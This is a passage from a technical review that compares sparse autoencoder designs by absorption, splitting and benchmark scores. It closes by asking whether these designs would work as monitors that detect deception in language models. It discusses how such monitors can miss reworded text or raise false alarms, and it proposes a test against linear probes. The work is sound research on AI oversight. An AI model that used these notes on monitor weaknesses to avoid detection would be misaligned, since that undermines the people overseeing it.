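| Jin and colleagues, L0 of 100 | BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.962 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.960 |
| | C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.963 |
| Shen and colleagues, L0 of about 50 | BatchTopK | 0.514 | – | 66.8% |
| | Matryoshka | 0.127 | – | 68.0% |
| | Tree SAE (L0 of 41) | 0.051 | – | 66.3% |
| | AG-SAE | 0.092 | – | 67.0% |

In all three studies, the Matryoshka design reduced absorption to between a tenth and a quarter of the ordinary SAE's level, though only comparisons within a study are fair. This is the best-supported gain because two of the three studies came from groups promoting a rival design.

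The evidence on splitting is weaker. At an L0 of 100, even the ordinary SAE needed only 1.10 latents per letter, and the uncertainty ranges for BatchTopK and C²R overlap.

The ranking of the newer designs is less certain. Jin and colleagues write that C²R had the lowest absorption over five training runs, but by their own figures Matryoshka's was lower. C²R did have less absorption than Matryoshka on Qwen3-8B, but even the ordinary SAE had an absorption score of only 0.007 there.

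Tree SAE has the lowest absorption in Shen and colleagues' comparison. They say that its lower L0 gives it an advantage, although sparser SAEs usually absorb more. In a sample of its parent–child pairs, 19% passed all three of their tests, compared with 70% for their own AG-SAE. In Cao and colleagues' test, Tree SAEs had far more valid pairs than the other designs, so each group's SAE did best on the test of hierarchy that the group had chosen.

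### What the benchmarks can distinguish

Karvonen and colleagues made the broadest comparison of SAE designs with SAEBench, a suite of eight measures. At a width of 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five measures, although TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations better. The differences between designs were clearer at this width than at smaller ones such as 16,000. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs often no longer scored best.

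One of the five measures tests whether an SAE separates concepts that occur together. The researchers train a classifier on data in which profession and gender always coincide, zero the latents most closely linked to gender, and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. Most designs scored worse on this measure as they got wider, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. But hierarchical designs had no advantage on the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because it represents these concepts less well.

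The measure closest to an alarm based on one latent is how well the best single latent classifies a text. All the designs scored within a narrow range, and basic ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 scored best. The test averages each latent's activation over the whole text, so a latent can score well even if it doesn't activate on the token that matters.

Some measures may also not test what they are supposed to. SAEBench has a second test of separation, which zeroes the latents for one category and checks that only the classifier for that category gets worse. The two tests should largely agree, but Karvonen and colleagues found that only the second favoured an L0 above 400. *Feature Hedging* reports that the two also preferred different weights for the Matryoshka levels, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

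Chanin's May 2026 audit found that two benchmark metrics were unfit for use and that most of the others could not distinguish between similar SAEs. A small lead on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one design is better.

The audit did not cover absorption, but the reductions there are too large to be explained by differences between training runs. Over Jin and colleagues' five runs, the 95% confidence interval for absorption was 0.167 to 0.215 with BatchTopK and 0.029 to 0.043 with Matryoshka. It is less clear what these reductions mean for an alarm. The metric covers only words that start with the letter, so it doesn't show whether hedging also makes a latent fire on other words.

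SynthSAEBench scores each latent as a classifier for a known feature in artificial data, so it counts false alarms as well as misses. This is much closer to what an operator needs to know than a reconstruction score is. For example, Cao and colleagues found that the Matching Pursuit design reconstructed activations best but had more splitting and absorption than TopK.

Shen and colleagues built a smaller test using SynthSAEBench's method of generating data. It had 24 features, a third of which had two parents. The ordinary SAE and AG-SAE each recovered all 24, while Matryoshka recovered 19 and Tree SAE 10. In Bussmann and colleagues' own artificial test, where every feature had a single parent, the Matryoshka SAE recovered the features and the ordinary SAE absorbed them. The results therefore depend partly on how the features in a test are related.

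Bussmann and colleagues also tested Matryoshka SAEs on a language model trained only on chess games, where the true state of the board is known. At a low L0, the Matryoshka SAEs represented the board about as well as the other designs did, and at a higher L0 they did slightly worse. The model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so the researchers put more weight on their results for Gemma.

### The missing test on a monitor

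None of the four papers introducing these designs reports a test on a monitoring task, such as detecting deception or harmful requests. The closest results concern classifying ordinary text and changing a model's behaviour. For example, Shen and colleagues found that zeroing AG-SAE's main latent for a letter lowered the model's score for that letter by 3.91 on average, compared with 3.23 for an ordinary SAE. This suggests that AG-SAE captures more of the concept in one latent, but it doesn't show how often that latent fires on harmless text.

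A low absorption score also doesn't mean that latents will still fire when the text is reworded. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls with width in Matryoshka SAEs too. Rank stabilisation targets this problem directly, but Huang and colleagues didn't test it on a monitoring task either.

To test the repairs directly, researchers would train an ordinary SAE and a repaired one on the same activations, with the same width and L0 and several seeds each. They would then compare groups of latents from both against a linear probe on a new kind of lie, using the procedure described earlier for a standing alarm. The harmless cases should include topics that often accompany lies, such as money, because hedging would cause false alarms there. If the repaired SAE beat the ordinary one but not the probe, an operator would have little reason to retrain a dictionary for a standing alarm.
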